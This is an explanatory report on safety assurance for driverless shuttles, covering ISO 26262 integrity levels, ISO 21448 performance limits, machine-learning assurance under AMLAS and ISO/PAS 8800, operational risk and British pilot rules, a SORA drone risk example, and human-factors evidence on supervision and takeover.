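### Rating the loss of braking

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical, electronic and software parts. An analysis under ISO 26262 starts with the ways one system can malfunction. Brakes, for example, may fail to respond, respond weakly or late, or engage without a command. In a study of conventional hydraulic brakes, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, combined three methods of finding malfunctions. A hazard and operability study applies words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each function. Failure mode and effects analysis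 starts with a part and traces the effects of its failure up through the system. System-theoretic process analysis identifies commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked.

Engineers then pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4, a situation that takes up more than 10% of operating time.
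- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. At C1 at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer.

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. If no rating is zero, adding the three digits gives the same level: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

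Suppose a vehicle approaches an occupied crossing at 40 km/h. A pedestrian could die, so the severity is S3. In town a vehicle is nearly always close to a crossing, junction or stop, so the exposure is E4. The level then depends on whether anyone can control the failure.

| Malfunction | Vehicle | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes respond weakly | Minibus with a driver | C1: the driver presses harder | B |
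| Brakes respond weakly | Driverless shuttle | C3: nobody can compensate | D |
| Brakes do not respond | Minibus with a driver | C2: the driver pulls the parking brake | C |
| Brakes do not respond | Driverless shuttle | C3: nobody can compensate | D |

The C2 rating is generous, and many analysts would rate the minibus driver C3 because few people find the parking brake in time. Weak brakes are a better example of the difference, since drivers compensate for them without thinking.

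The shuttle company has no such driver, because its remote assistants may not drive the shuttles and the passengers have no controls. Under ISO 26262, the actions of other people in danger also count, such as a pedestrian jumping clear, but the company could hardly show that nine in ten pedestrians, including children, would manage it. Fitting a pedal for passengers would create another problem. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that NHTSA considers a pedal in a fully autonomous taxi a hazard, because an occupant could press it and disrupt the ADS.

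The company also cannot use its own backup brake to justify a lower rating, because engineers rate the system as if it had no safety mechanisms. The backup can, however, help the system reach level D.

### Hardware and software measures

Engineers use the rating to set a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the level. For the shuttles, the goal could be "When the ADS commands braking, the shuttle slows by at least 4 m/s² (ASIL D)." Engineers derive hardware and software requirements from the goal, and may meet it with two independent level B brake circuits instead of one level D circuit. The circuits would not be independent if they shared a power supply or connector.

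Electromechanical brakes, which clamp the wheel with an electric motor, have to guarantee much less when the car also has hydraulic brakes in front. When Schrade wrote a dissertation on them, car makers were about to introduce them in this arrangement, on the rear axle only. For a vehicle with electric brakes alone, Schrade's analysis requires the system to guarantee low decelerations at level D.

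ISO 26262 treats two kinds of failure differently, according to the trade publication In Compliance Magazine. Systematic failures, such as a design error or a software bug, are the same in every copy of the product, and developers prevent them through their process, using reviews, coding rules, tests and traceable requirements. Random hardware failures happen when components wear out or break, and engineers control them with safety mechanisms and calculate how often those mechanisms will fail to control them.

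Only random hardware failures have a numerical limit. According to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020), they may violate a safety goal at a rate of at most 10 FIT at level D and 100 FIT at levels B and C. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so the level D limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Twenty shuttles that each run 15 hours a day accumulate 109,500 hours a year, so at this limit a random hardware failure would make one of them lose its brakes about once in 900 years.

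The limit applies to each safety goal separately. At the shuttles' average speed of 20 km/h, 10 FIT comes to 0.05 violations per 100 million km, so a vehicle with twenty level D goals, each exactly at the limit, would have one violation per 100 million km. If every violation killed someone, the hardware alone would exceed the American death rate of 0.7 to 0.9. Most violations do not kill anyone, but the company has to add up the rates for all the goals before it can call the hardware risk negligible.

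Level D also requires at least 99% of the hardware's failure rate to come from faults that do not violate the safety goal directly. Of that share, at least 90% must come from faults that do not stay hidden until a second fault occurs. In an ordinary car, a fault does not count as hidden if the driver would notice it, for example through a soft pedal or a warning light. A driverless shuttle loses that credit too, so the ADS or the workshop has to detect those faults.

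The calculation also holds only for the components' life. A worked example in In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* uses 9,500 hours as a typical useful life for a car. A shuttle reaches that in 21 months, so a supplier's figure for brake electronics in private cars may be correct for those cars but not apply to the fleet.

No such figure exists for software, because software does not wear out. The level D argument for software relies on evidence that the developer worked carefully and tested thoroughly, which makes bugs less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

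### A camera with nothing wrong with it

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate performance in a system without faults, or from foreseeable misuse.

Suppose a shuttle is driving towards a low sun, and the bright sky washes out part of its camera image. A woman in a dark coat steps onto a crossing, and the software mistakes her for a shadow. The camera meets its specification, and a new one of the same type would produce the same image.

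Whether this is a fault depends on the specification, and small changes to the story move it from one standard to the other:

- If the camera's exposure control has failed and the image is whiter than the data sheet allows, the cause is a hardware fault and ISO 26262 applies.
- If a programmer's mistake discards bright frames that the specification says to keep, the cause is a software fault and ISO 26262 applies again.
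- If everything meets its specification, but nobody specified that the system must see a dark figure against a low sun, the problem belongs to ISO 21448.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second identical camera protects the shuttle if the first one breaks, but sun glare can blind both. To deal with glare, the company needs to add a different kind of sensor (such as radar), improve the software, lower the speed, or exclude those conditions from the ODD.

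Low sun in this example is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, meaning a feature of the situation that turns a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. Triggering conditions often combine. For example, low sun, a wet road that reflects it and dark clothing can together cause an error that none of them would cause alone. Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition, such as a passenger holding the door open for a friend.

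The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design and testing again. They can't test unknown scenarios directly, so they search for them with long drives, randomised simulation and records from service. Once a scenario is found, it counts as known and engineers can work on it.

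It is hard to know when to stop searching for new triggering conditions. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough guide. It puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose the test shuttles detected a pedestrian late or not at all 400 times in 200,000 km, and 24 of the triggering conditions behind these cases occurred only once. About 6% of future cases would then have a new cause. With one case every 500 km, the fleet would meet a new cause about every 8,300 km, or every day and a half in service. Most would be harmless, but the search is clearly unfinished. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it does not carry over to another town, or from summer to November.

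### What machine learning changes

The low-sun case becomes harder if a neural network does the detection. Nobody specified how the network should respond to each image, so engineers can't check its responses against a specification. They usually treat its mistakes as performance limits, but the process that ISO 26262 prescribes for software also loses much of its value, because reviewers can't read millions of learned parameters as they would code.

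*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the requirements they write down. A developer can't write a definition of "pedestrian" that covers every case, such as a child in a costume or a man behind a wheelbarrow. Machine learning appeals to developers partly because a model can learn from examples instead of a written definition. But rare events cause many of the accidents, and there are few examples of them to learn from.

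The training data therefore serve as part of the specification, and the shuttle cannot be relied on to handle situations missing from them. After training, new kinds of scooter appear, the seasons change, and a supplier may alter a lens coating. These changes affect the network's inputs, so its performance can get worse even if nobody modifies the network.

### The AMLAS argument, step by step

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages, each of which produces a GSN fragment. Its evidence consists of 34 documents, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example that combines AMLAS with the SOTIF process for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The shuttles' pedestrian detector would go through the stages as follows.

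**Scoping.** The hazard analysis gives the detector a requirement in ordinary language. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. The requirement can be less strict if a radar backs up the camera.

**Requirements.** Developers translate safety requirements into measurable targets, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and doing so in any pose and in all the lighting conditions the system will encounter. The safety argument must justify this translation, because a single accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30.

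**Data.** The developer argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest of these. For example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, and some will have no images. The developer has to find those gaps and explain why they are tolerable. Labels also matter. In one medical study, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. A model for kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, so a high overall score could hide poor performance on women.

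In the learning stage, the team trains several candidate models, tests them on data held back from training, and records the reasons for its choices. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test in which a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight. To fix this, the team collects more sunlit images, trains again, and checks that nothing else has got worse, whereas a programmer fixing ordinary software would look for the faulty line.

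**Verification.** People who are independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, and look for realistic ways to make it fail. The data is kept secret because a developer who knows which image failed can train the model until it passes that image without fixing the general weakness. Mathematical proofs are also possible, but they currently establish less than they seem to. For example, a proof that a network gives the same answer for one image if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is exact, but it provides almost no evidence about how the network performs in rain.

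**Deployment.** The developer shows that the component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle, that monitors check whether the assumptions behind it hold, and that the vehicle can tolerate the remaining errors. In one of the guidance's examples, a car hands control to a person when the light falls below a set level. The shuttles would have to reach a mitigated risk condition instead.

In another example, a detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the shuttle goes by the majority of five consecutive frames. If errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But low sun can cause errors in all five frames. If glare cuts the detector's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, even if the errors are otherwise independent, so voting makes detection worse when the detector is already weak. A developer who cites the 94% has to account for conditions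 that affect all the frames.

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development, relying on templates that people must fill in by hand, and connecting only weakly to the safety case of the whole system. The first criticism is fair, because the guidance requires monitoring in service but leaves the argument about observed behaviour to other documents. The connection to the whole system is better than they suggest, since the top claim of the AMLAS argument refers to the system's requirements and York's later SACE guidance supplies the argument above it. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release, so it fits a pedestrian detector much better than a system that learns to drive by trial and error.

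### ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, tailors ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the work begins with an assurance argument and the safety requirements for the AI, then moves on to data management and model development. Sources for the requirements include the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system will receive, and weaknesses found in operation. Developers revisit the requirements repeatedly, so a failure caused by low sun on the road should lead to a new requirement as well as new image data.

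Developers don't always need all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds. It leaves out ISO 21448 on the grounds that the system has no complex sensors. The shuttles' detector relies almost entirely on such sensors, so it needs all three.

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 overlap, and a company could use AMLAS patterns to build the argument that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. ISO/PAS 8800 is less helpful for newer kinds of model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sketches a GSN argument for a vehicle that contains a large language model, with delayed steering as the hazard, and finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. One reason is latency, since a correct answer that arrives late is still dangerous. Another is that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections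 on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what people want from it.

### One network for the whole task

Most of these methods assume a component with a defined function. In a modular system, one part detects objects, another predicts their movement and a third plans the route. An end-to-end system replaces these parts with a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Developers like this approach because it adapts to traffic and does not need expensive three-dimensional maps.

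This is a considerable loss for a safety case. The requirement to identify pedestrians 50 metres from a crossing cannot be assigned to any part of the network, because no part is dedicated to identifying pedestrians. Some developers also train the network to list the objects it detects, but the list proves little unless the developer can show that the driving depends on it. Without such intermediate claims, the argument rests mainly on how the whole vehicle behaves, and the company faces the mileage problem again.

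End-to-end systems also make accidents harder to investigate. After a crash with a modular shuttle, an investigator can check whether the system detected the pedestrian, and then whether it predicted her path correctly. With an end-to-end system, the investigator has only images and a braking command. Even if the shuttle avoids the crash in a replay with slightly different images, that doesn't explain why the original crash happened.

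Japan raised these problems in a paper for the UN working group on automated driving, which scheduled a session in Sydney for 6–9 October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the paper lists limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. It proposes that the group list the issues, discuss them and possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments. The draft mandate for the group's next phase, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets a deadline of January 2029 and calls for technology-neutral rules, which would be hard to reconcile with a requirement for end-to-end systems alone.

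*E2Eに係る安全性評価方法の確立事業* (2026), a project plan from Japan's economy ministry (METI), states that no established method exists for evaluating the safety of end-to-end driving. It aims for vehicles that drive themselves with no one on board by about 2030. METI plans two kinds of simulation. One shows the network recorded video, for example of a red light, and checks whether it brakes, which METI compares to the written part of a driving test. The other, like the practical part, lets the network drive through a three-dimensional scene reconstructed from images, to which engineers can add objects. Recorded video can't reveal errors that build up, because the network's decisions don't change what it sees next. The reconstructed scene can, if it reproduces conditions such as glare faithfully enough.

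METI also wants a separate module to assist the network. This could restore part of the argument, since engineers could specify a simple emergency brake and develop it to a high integrity level. But the module must also detect the woman in the dark coat, and if it uses the same camera, it will miss her for the same reason.

### Where the numbers come from

The detector's target still needs a source. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to divide the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component. It argues that those standards do not make this possible for cars that drive themselves and can hand control back to a person. AMLAS likewise assumes that the requirements it receives are correct. A developer can therefore follow every document and still have no source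 for the target, because each document relies on another to provide it.

The shuttle company can try to derive it. Its standard, the competent and careful driver, has 0.5 injury crashes per million km in the invented figures used so far. Suppose the company lets missed pedestrians account for a tenth of that, or 0.05, a shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian every 2 km, and one missed pedestrian in ten is hurt. Each million km then includes 500,000 such encounters and allows half a miss, so the shuttle may miss one pedestrian in a million. To support that with 95% confidence from driving alone, the fleet would need about three million encounters without a miss, or 6 million km over nearly three years.

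An accuracy of 0.93 per frame is far short of one miss in a million encounters, so the safety case has to show how repeated frames and other sensors reduce the miss rate, allowing for the errors they share. The rest of the calculation depends on how often people step out on the town's streets, which the operator has to supply.

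## Operational risk in the place of use

Operational risk is the risk that comes from where and when a system runs and from who runs it. For the shuttles, it depends partly on how often people step out in front of them. Banks use the same term for losses from fraud, clerical mistakes and computer failures. A shuttle company can suffer such losses too, but the safety case leaves them out because losing money doesn't injure anyone.

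*Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (PAS 1881, 2020), a specification from the British standards body BSI, separates operational safety from system safety. System safety covers faults, performance limits and cybersecurity. Operational safety covers how the vehicle interacts with its route, operators, passengers and other road users.

Some hazards involve both system safety and operational risk. Suppose a shuttle drives through wet roadworks one evening and returns to the depot with mud over its left-hand camera. The cleaner is off sick, and the next morning a dispatcher sends the shuttle out with the camera still dirty. Every component works, but at the first junction the shuttle pulls out in front of a cyclist approaching from the left.

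Under ISO 21448 the mud is a triggering condition, which the developer could have foreseen and countered with a washer or a blockage warning. But the operator knew about the roadworks, ran the depot and let the shuttle leave. One way to classify the hazard is to ask whether changing only the depot or only the shuttle would have prevented the harm. The hazard is operational because the same shuttle would have been safe with a better depot. It is also a system hazard because a self-cleaning camera would have prevented the harm even with the same careless depot, so it needs an entry in both safety cases. A software bug that no depot could find is only the developer's responsibility, and a timetable that sends shuttles past a school as the children come out is only the operator's.

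### Assessing the streets and the depot

An operational risk assessment starts with what could go wrong on particular streets with particular staff. In one British trial that BSI describes, the team listed the events it most wanted to avoid and traced their causes and consequences. It then scored each on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Such a grid helps a team decide what to examine first, but multiplying the two scores can mislead, because a weekly scraped bumper and a very rare death can both score five.

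Route selection comes early because it removes hazards, so later measures don't have to control them. The teams in BSI's case studies walked their routes, studied collision records and consulted people with local knowledge. In one project, engineers also introduced faults on a closed track and measured how far the vehicle swerved before the safety driver, a trained person on board, corrected it. Where the space beside the lane was narrower than that distance, the driver had to take over before reaching any hazard at the edge.

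The company then has to estimate how many people each route exposes to its shuttles. Suppose 300 children use one crossing in the half hour after school, and about ten people use it in each of the other 29 half hours of the service day. About half of the crossing's pedestrians then use it in that one half hour. If the shuttles take a parallel street during that time, they meet about half as many people at the crossing, and the service barely changes.

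Dispatch rules turn the assessment into a decision that somebody makes every morning. A dispatcher might release a shuttle only if:

- a named person has cleaned and inspected its sensors since its last trip;
- no overdue maintenance or open fault report remains;
- the forecast stays within the weather limits;
- the control room has its full staff;
- nobody has reported new roadworks on the route.

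BSI also required criteria for calling off a trial, and its examples include standing water, overgrown vegetation, parked vehicles and a tired operator. These criteria work only to the extent that the dispatcher is free to apply them. If the depot faces a penalty for a missing shuttle but not for a dirty one, the safety case should not assume that the dispatcher will always hold the dirty one back.

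### PAS 1881 and the British pilots

BSI replaced the 2020 text in April 2022, then issued another full revision, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, on 16 March 2026. The main changes BSI lists include a requirement for route assessments that feed into the risk assessment, and stricter rules on modifying the base vehicle and on reviewing and approving safety cases.

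The company can borrow methods from the current PAS 1881 for its shuttles, but can't cite it as covering the service. The 2026 edition applies where a safety driver or operator sits inside the vehicle, watches continuously and can intervene immediately, whereas the shuttles carry only passengers. The 2020 edition also covered vehicles that a person monitored remotely, and required the company to show that remote monitoring was at least as safe as having an alert and competent driver in the vehicle.

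Driverless services instead come under a pilot scheme, for which the government published guidance on 31 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), the vehicle must be approved, registered and listed as capable of driving itself. It also needs a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot meet. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives the example of the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. To get the order, the applicant must show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and that the operator can detect and respond to problems during journeys.

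A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit, and must supply operational, deployment safety and incident management plans to get one. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* says the permit regulations start on 15 May 2026 and permits can last up to five years. The duty to keep the safety argument current matters over a term that long. The law firm Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* describes that duty as continuous. Operators must maintain a safety case and a safety management system that cover the system's limits, operational risk, remote supervision, maintenance, software updates and cybersecurity.

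Approval also depends on where the service runs. Under the official guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may run. In London, that authority is Transport for London. Mondaq reports that its head recently said that no autonomous vehicle operating in Britain met the city's requirements.

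### One drone flight through SORA

Drone regulators have gone further than road regulators in calculating risk from the place of use. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, maintains their method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5 appeared in May 2024, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets targets of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.

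Suppose a hospital wants to fly prescriptions to a village surgery. The drone measures 2.5 metres between its blade tips, can reach 30 m/s and flies beyond the pilot's sight. Most of the route crosses fields, but one stretch passes over a housing estate with 3,000 people per km².

1. **Describe the operation.** The hospital maps the corridor, a contingency volume around it for abnormal situations, and a ground risk buffer where the drone should come down if the crew loses control.
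2. **Find the intrinsic ground risk class.** The drone's size and speed fix the column of a table, and the highest population density under the corridor and buffer fixes the row. The fields don't dilute the estate, so the class is 6.
3. **Subtract ground mitigations.** The drone can't break through a roof, so people indoors are sheltered, which takes off one class. A parachute with test evidence takes off another. The final class is 4.
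4. **Find the initial air risk class.** The classes run from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d. The example assumes class c.
5. **Reduce the air risk by planning.** The hospital flies only when the nearby airfield is closed, and the authority accepts class b.
6. **Set requirements for avoiding aircraft in flight.** Class b calls for a low level of robustness. At low altitude the drone would usually escape by descending quickly.
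7. **Look up the assurance level**, which runs from I to VI. Ground class 4 and air class b give level III.
8. **Set containment requirements** for the surroundings. In three minutes at full speed the drone could stray 5.4 km. Low containment is enough if the average density there stays below 50,000 people per km² and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km.
9. **Read off the operational safety objectives.** There are 17, covering matters such as crew training, maintenance, procedures, weather and the drone's design. The level determines how robustly the hospital must meet each one.
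10. **Assemble the safety portfolio**, a structured argument with the evidence for everything above.

JARUS rates a measure on how much it reduces risk and how well the applicant has shown this, and takes the lower rating as the measure's robustness. Usually the applicant declares compliance for low assurance, supplies evidence for medium, and has a competent third party check compliance for high. If the hospital only declares that its parachute complies, the parachute's robustness is low even if it works very well, and the hospital gets no reduction for it in step 3.

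The hospital could also use a route along the river, where the density never exceeds 400 people per km² and the intrinsic class is 5. The table compares the options.

| Version of the flight | Ground class | Air class | Assurance level | Objectives not required / low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the estate, parachute, airfield closed | 4 | b | III | 1 / 6 / 9 / 1 |
| Over the estate, parachute, airfield open | 4 | c | IV | 0 / 1 / 12 / 4 |
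| Along the river, no parachute, airfield closed | 4 | b | III | 1 / 6 / 9 / 1 |
| Along the river, parachute, airfield closed | 3 | b | II | 6 / 10 / 1 / 0 |

The detour lowers the ground risk class as much as the parachute does, and it doesn't depend on a device deploying correctly. When the airfield is open, though, neither measure lowers the assurance level, because air risk class c gives level IV for every ground risk class up to 5. The hospital can work this out before it buys anything.

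The method counts only deaths among people uninvolved in the flight, so it leaves out injuries, damage to infrastructure and collisions between drones. A few more houses can move a route into a higher risk class even though the risk has hardly changed. JARUS describes the objectives as the collected experience of many experts, so any rate of lost control inferred from meeting them depends partly on judgement. EASA's *The Innovative Air Mobility Hub eSORA User Guide* (2025) reports that many applications contain errors or omissions, largely because operators misunderstand the rules and the process.

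### When a narrower domain makes up for a weakness

The detour along the river changes only where the drone flies. A shuttle company can likewise change where its shuttles drive by narrowing the ODD. In the invented figures it has reason to, because the shuttles still have 0.6 injury crashes per million km after the speed cut, above the limit of 0.5.

Suppose the company finds that heavy rain accounts for much of the excess. Over 100 million km the shuttles would have 60 injury crashes, 13 of them in the 2 million km driven in heavy rain. The other 98 million km would have 47 crashes, or 0.48 per million km. If the company excludes heavy rain from the ODD, the shuttles pass with no change to their software. The company would have to estimate these rates from tests and simulation, because the fleet drives only about 44,000 km a year in heavy rain.

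But showers start while shuttles are on the road. If the average downpour lasts 20 minutes and the company needs five minutes to get every shuttle off the street, a quarter of the heavy-rain driving remains. The rate is then 0.51, which is still too high. To reach 0.5, the company has to clear the streets within 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The restriction therefore depends on how quickly the company detects heavy rain and reacts to it, and the safety case needs evidence of both. Emergency management covers how the shuttles stop and how staff reach the passengers.

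A margin makes this easier. In SORA, a drone that enters the contingency volume is still inside its approved operation, but the crew must act to bring it back. The shuttle company could likewise stop sending out shuttles when rain reaches two-thirds of the ODD limit, and recall those already out when radar shows a downpour approaching.

How well a restriction works depends on how the system detects that it has reached the limit. Limits on streets and hours are the easiest to enforce because the company can build them into the route software. Low sun can be handled in a similar way. The sun's position is predictable from the date and time, so a timetable can keep shuttles off an east–west street just after dawn. Rain is harder because it has to be measured, and a gauge at the depot may be dry while the far end of the route floods.

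Mud is the worst of these cases because the camera it blocks may also be the one used to check for blockage. If the software compares each image with the first image of the day, it will miss mud that was already there. For this reason, BSI's 2020 text required the safety case to explain how the driving system verifies that it is inside its ODD. An independent check, such as a cleaner with a torch or a comparison with another sensor, is better evidence than the camera's check of itself.

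A restriction also can't protect against a weakness that nobody has found, or one whose trigger the company can't avoid. For example, the company can avoid running the shuttles in low sun, but it can't avoid people in dark coats.

### Developer and operator

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle travels with nobody on board responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The government aims to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. Until then, the applicant for a special order must meet requirements for both the vehicle and the operation. An operator that buys its shuttles must therefore show that the software drives as well as a careful driver, although the manufacturer holds most of the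 evidence.

JARUS makes drone operators responsible for showing compliance with all 17 objectives, but six of them depend on the designer alone. EASA accepts a designer's statement of compliance up to level III, and expects a design verification report at level IV and a type certificate above that. In EASA's online system, the national authority can retrieve the designer's evidence without the operator seeing it. This protects trade secrets, but the operator may not know the conditions of the tests it relies on.

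The English health service has divided such duties in writing for longer. Two paired NHS standards cover clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each side must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. The hospital is supposed to start from the manufacturer's report and then examine its own wards, staff and procedures.

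A hazard can go uncontrolled even when the manufacturer and the hospital both keep hazard logs. Suppose a program marks urgent chest X-rays so that radiologists read them first. The manufacturer tests it on the assumption that a radiologist reads every other image within a day, so a missed cancer delays the patient's diagnosis by only a few hours. The hospital is short of radiologists and lets unmarked images wait six weeks because it assumes they are safe to leave. If 100 of the year's images show a cancer and the program misses one in ten, ten patients with cancer wait six weeks. The manufacturer records the hazard as controlled by the hospital, and the hospital records it as controlled by the manufacturer's testing.

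The same gap can leave the muddy camera undetected. Suppose two of the twenty shuttles come back with muddy cameras each day in November. A nightly wash that catches 95% of them and a blockage warning that catches 90% of the rest would together let one muddy shuttle onto the streets every 100 days on average, if their misses were independent. If the operator drops the wash because the shuttles have a warning, that becomes one every five days. If the manufacturer also raises the warning's threshold to avoid false alarms, trusting the wash to deal with ordinary dirt, up to two muddy shuttles leave every morning, even though each decision looks reasonable in the log of the side that made it.

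The railway's application conditions would expose the problem. The manufacturer would list the nightly wash as a condition of its safety case, and the operator would have to accept it explicitly and record every wash. The operator would likewise list the warning's detection rate as a condition on the vehicle. When the two companies review the logs together, they can also consider what each shared hazard would lead to without the other's measure, which for the camera is two muddy shuttles a day.

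## Human factors: the people the argument relies on

A driverless shuttle still depends on the cleaner who washes its cameras and the dispatcher who lets it leave the depot. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the systems they use, supervise or encounter. It has its own claim, 3.2, in the skeleton safety case for the shuttles, but most of the other claims also require somebody to notice something and act in time.

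| Person | What authors of safety cases usually assume |
|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test vehicle | Watches the road throughout and brakes before a mistake does harm |
| Fallback user, who must drive when the system asks | Is awake, in the driving seat and ready within seconds |
| Remote assistant | Answers promptly and understands the scene from video |
| Maintenance staff | Complete every step and notice rare defects |
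| Passengers | Keep clear of the doors and get out only where it is safe |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers | Treat a driverless vehicle like any other |

The shuttles carry a safety driver only during testing. They never have a fallback user, because passengers have no controls. Fallback users matter for private cars that drive themselves on some roads and hand control back to a person on others.

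### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, although the task had not changed.

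People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A safety driver's job gets harder as the vehicle improves, because the driver has to step in less often. Suppose a driver has to correct a test shuttle every 20 km at first, about once an hour, and every 2,000 km a year later, about once in 100 hours. Catching every mistake in the first month is weak evidence of how well the driver will do a year later, when weeks pass between mistakes and one may become dangerous within a second. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

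Depot staff face the same problem. An inspector who finds two muddy cameras a day in November may find none for weeks in June, and then overlook a cracked lens. Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners searching and measures how many they catch. The shuttle operator could similarly send an occasional deliberately dirtied camera through inspection.

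People who trust automation too much can fail to intervene even when they are looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers on a test track supervise a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, to which the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. The drivers apparently expected the car to cope. The share could be lower on public roads, because an obstacle on a test track may alarm people less than a real one, but the result weakens any safety argument that assumes a driver who is watching the road is ready to intervene.

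The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, takes a similar view in its *Briefing* (2026) on assisted driving, where the car steers but the driver remains responsible throughout. It argues that a driver can look ahead while thinking of something else, and that hands-off driving encourages over-confidence and slower reactions. ETSC reports no experiment of its own, but the test-track result supports its argument.

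### Taking over

Unlike a supervisor, a fallback user may look away until the system alerts them. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules distinguish ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. If an ADSF-1 user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph took to resume control when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.5 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 800 metres. A design that allows only the median time is too short for about half of takeovers, and the safety case has to cover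 those as well.

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel also has to rebuild situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is nearby and what it is about to do. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), another simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that when the automation switched off because drivers had been looking away from the road, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control. A takeover time of five seconds may therefore be accurate even if the driver has not yet noticed a motorcycle on the left.

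Simulator studies have limits as evidence. Participants know that something will probably happen, so they respond faster than an ordinary commuter would. The lack of urgency in Eriksson and Stanton's study, however, probably slowed its participants. More relevant evidence may come from the United States, where NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was studying transitions between drivers and automated systems, but none of the three reports it listed for the second half of 2025 covered these transitions.

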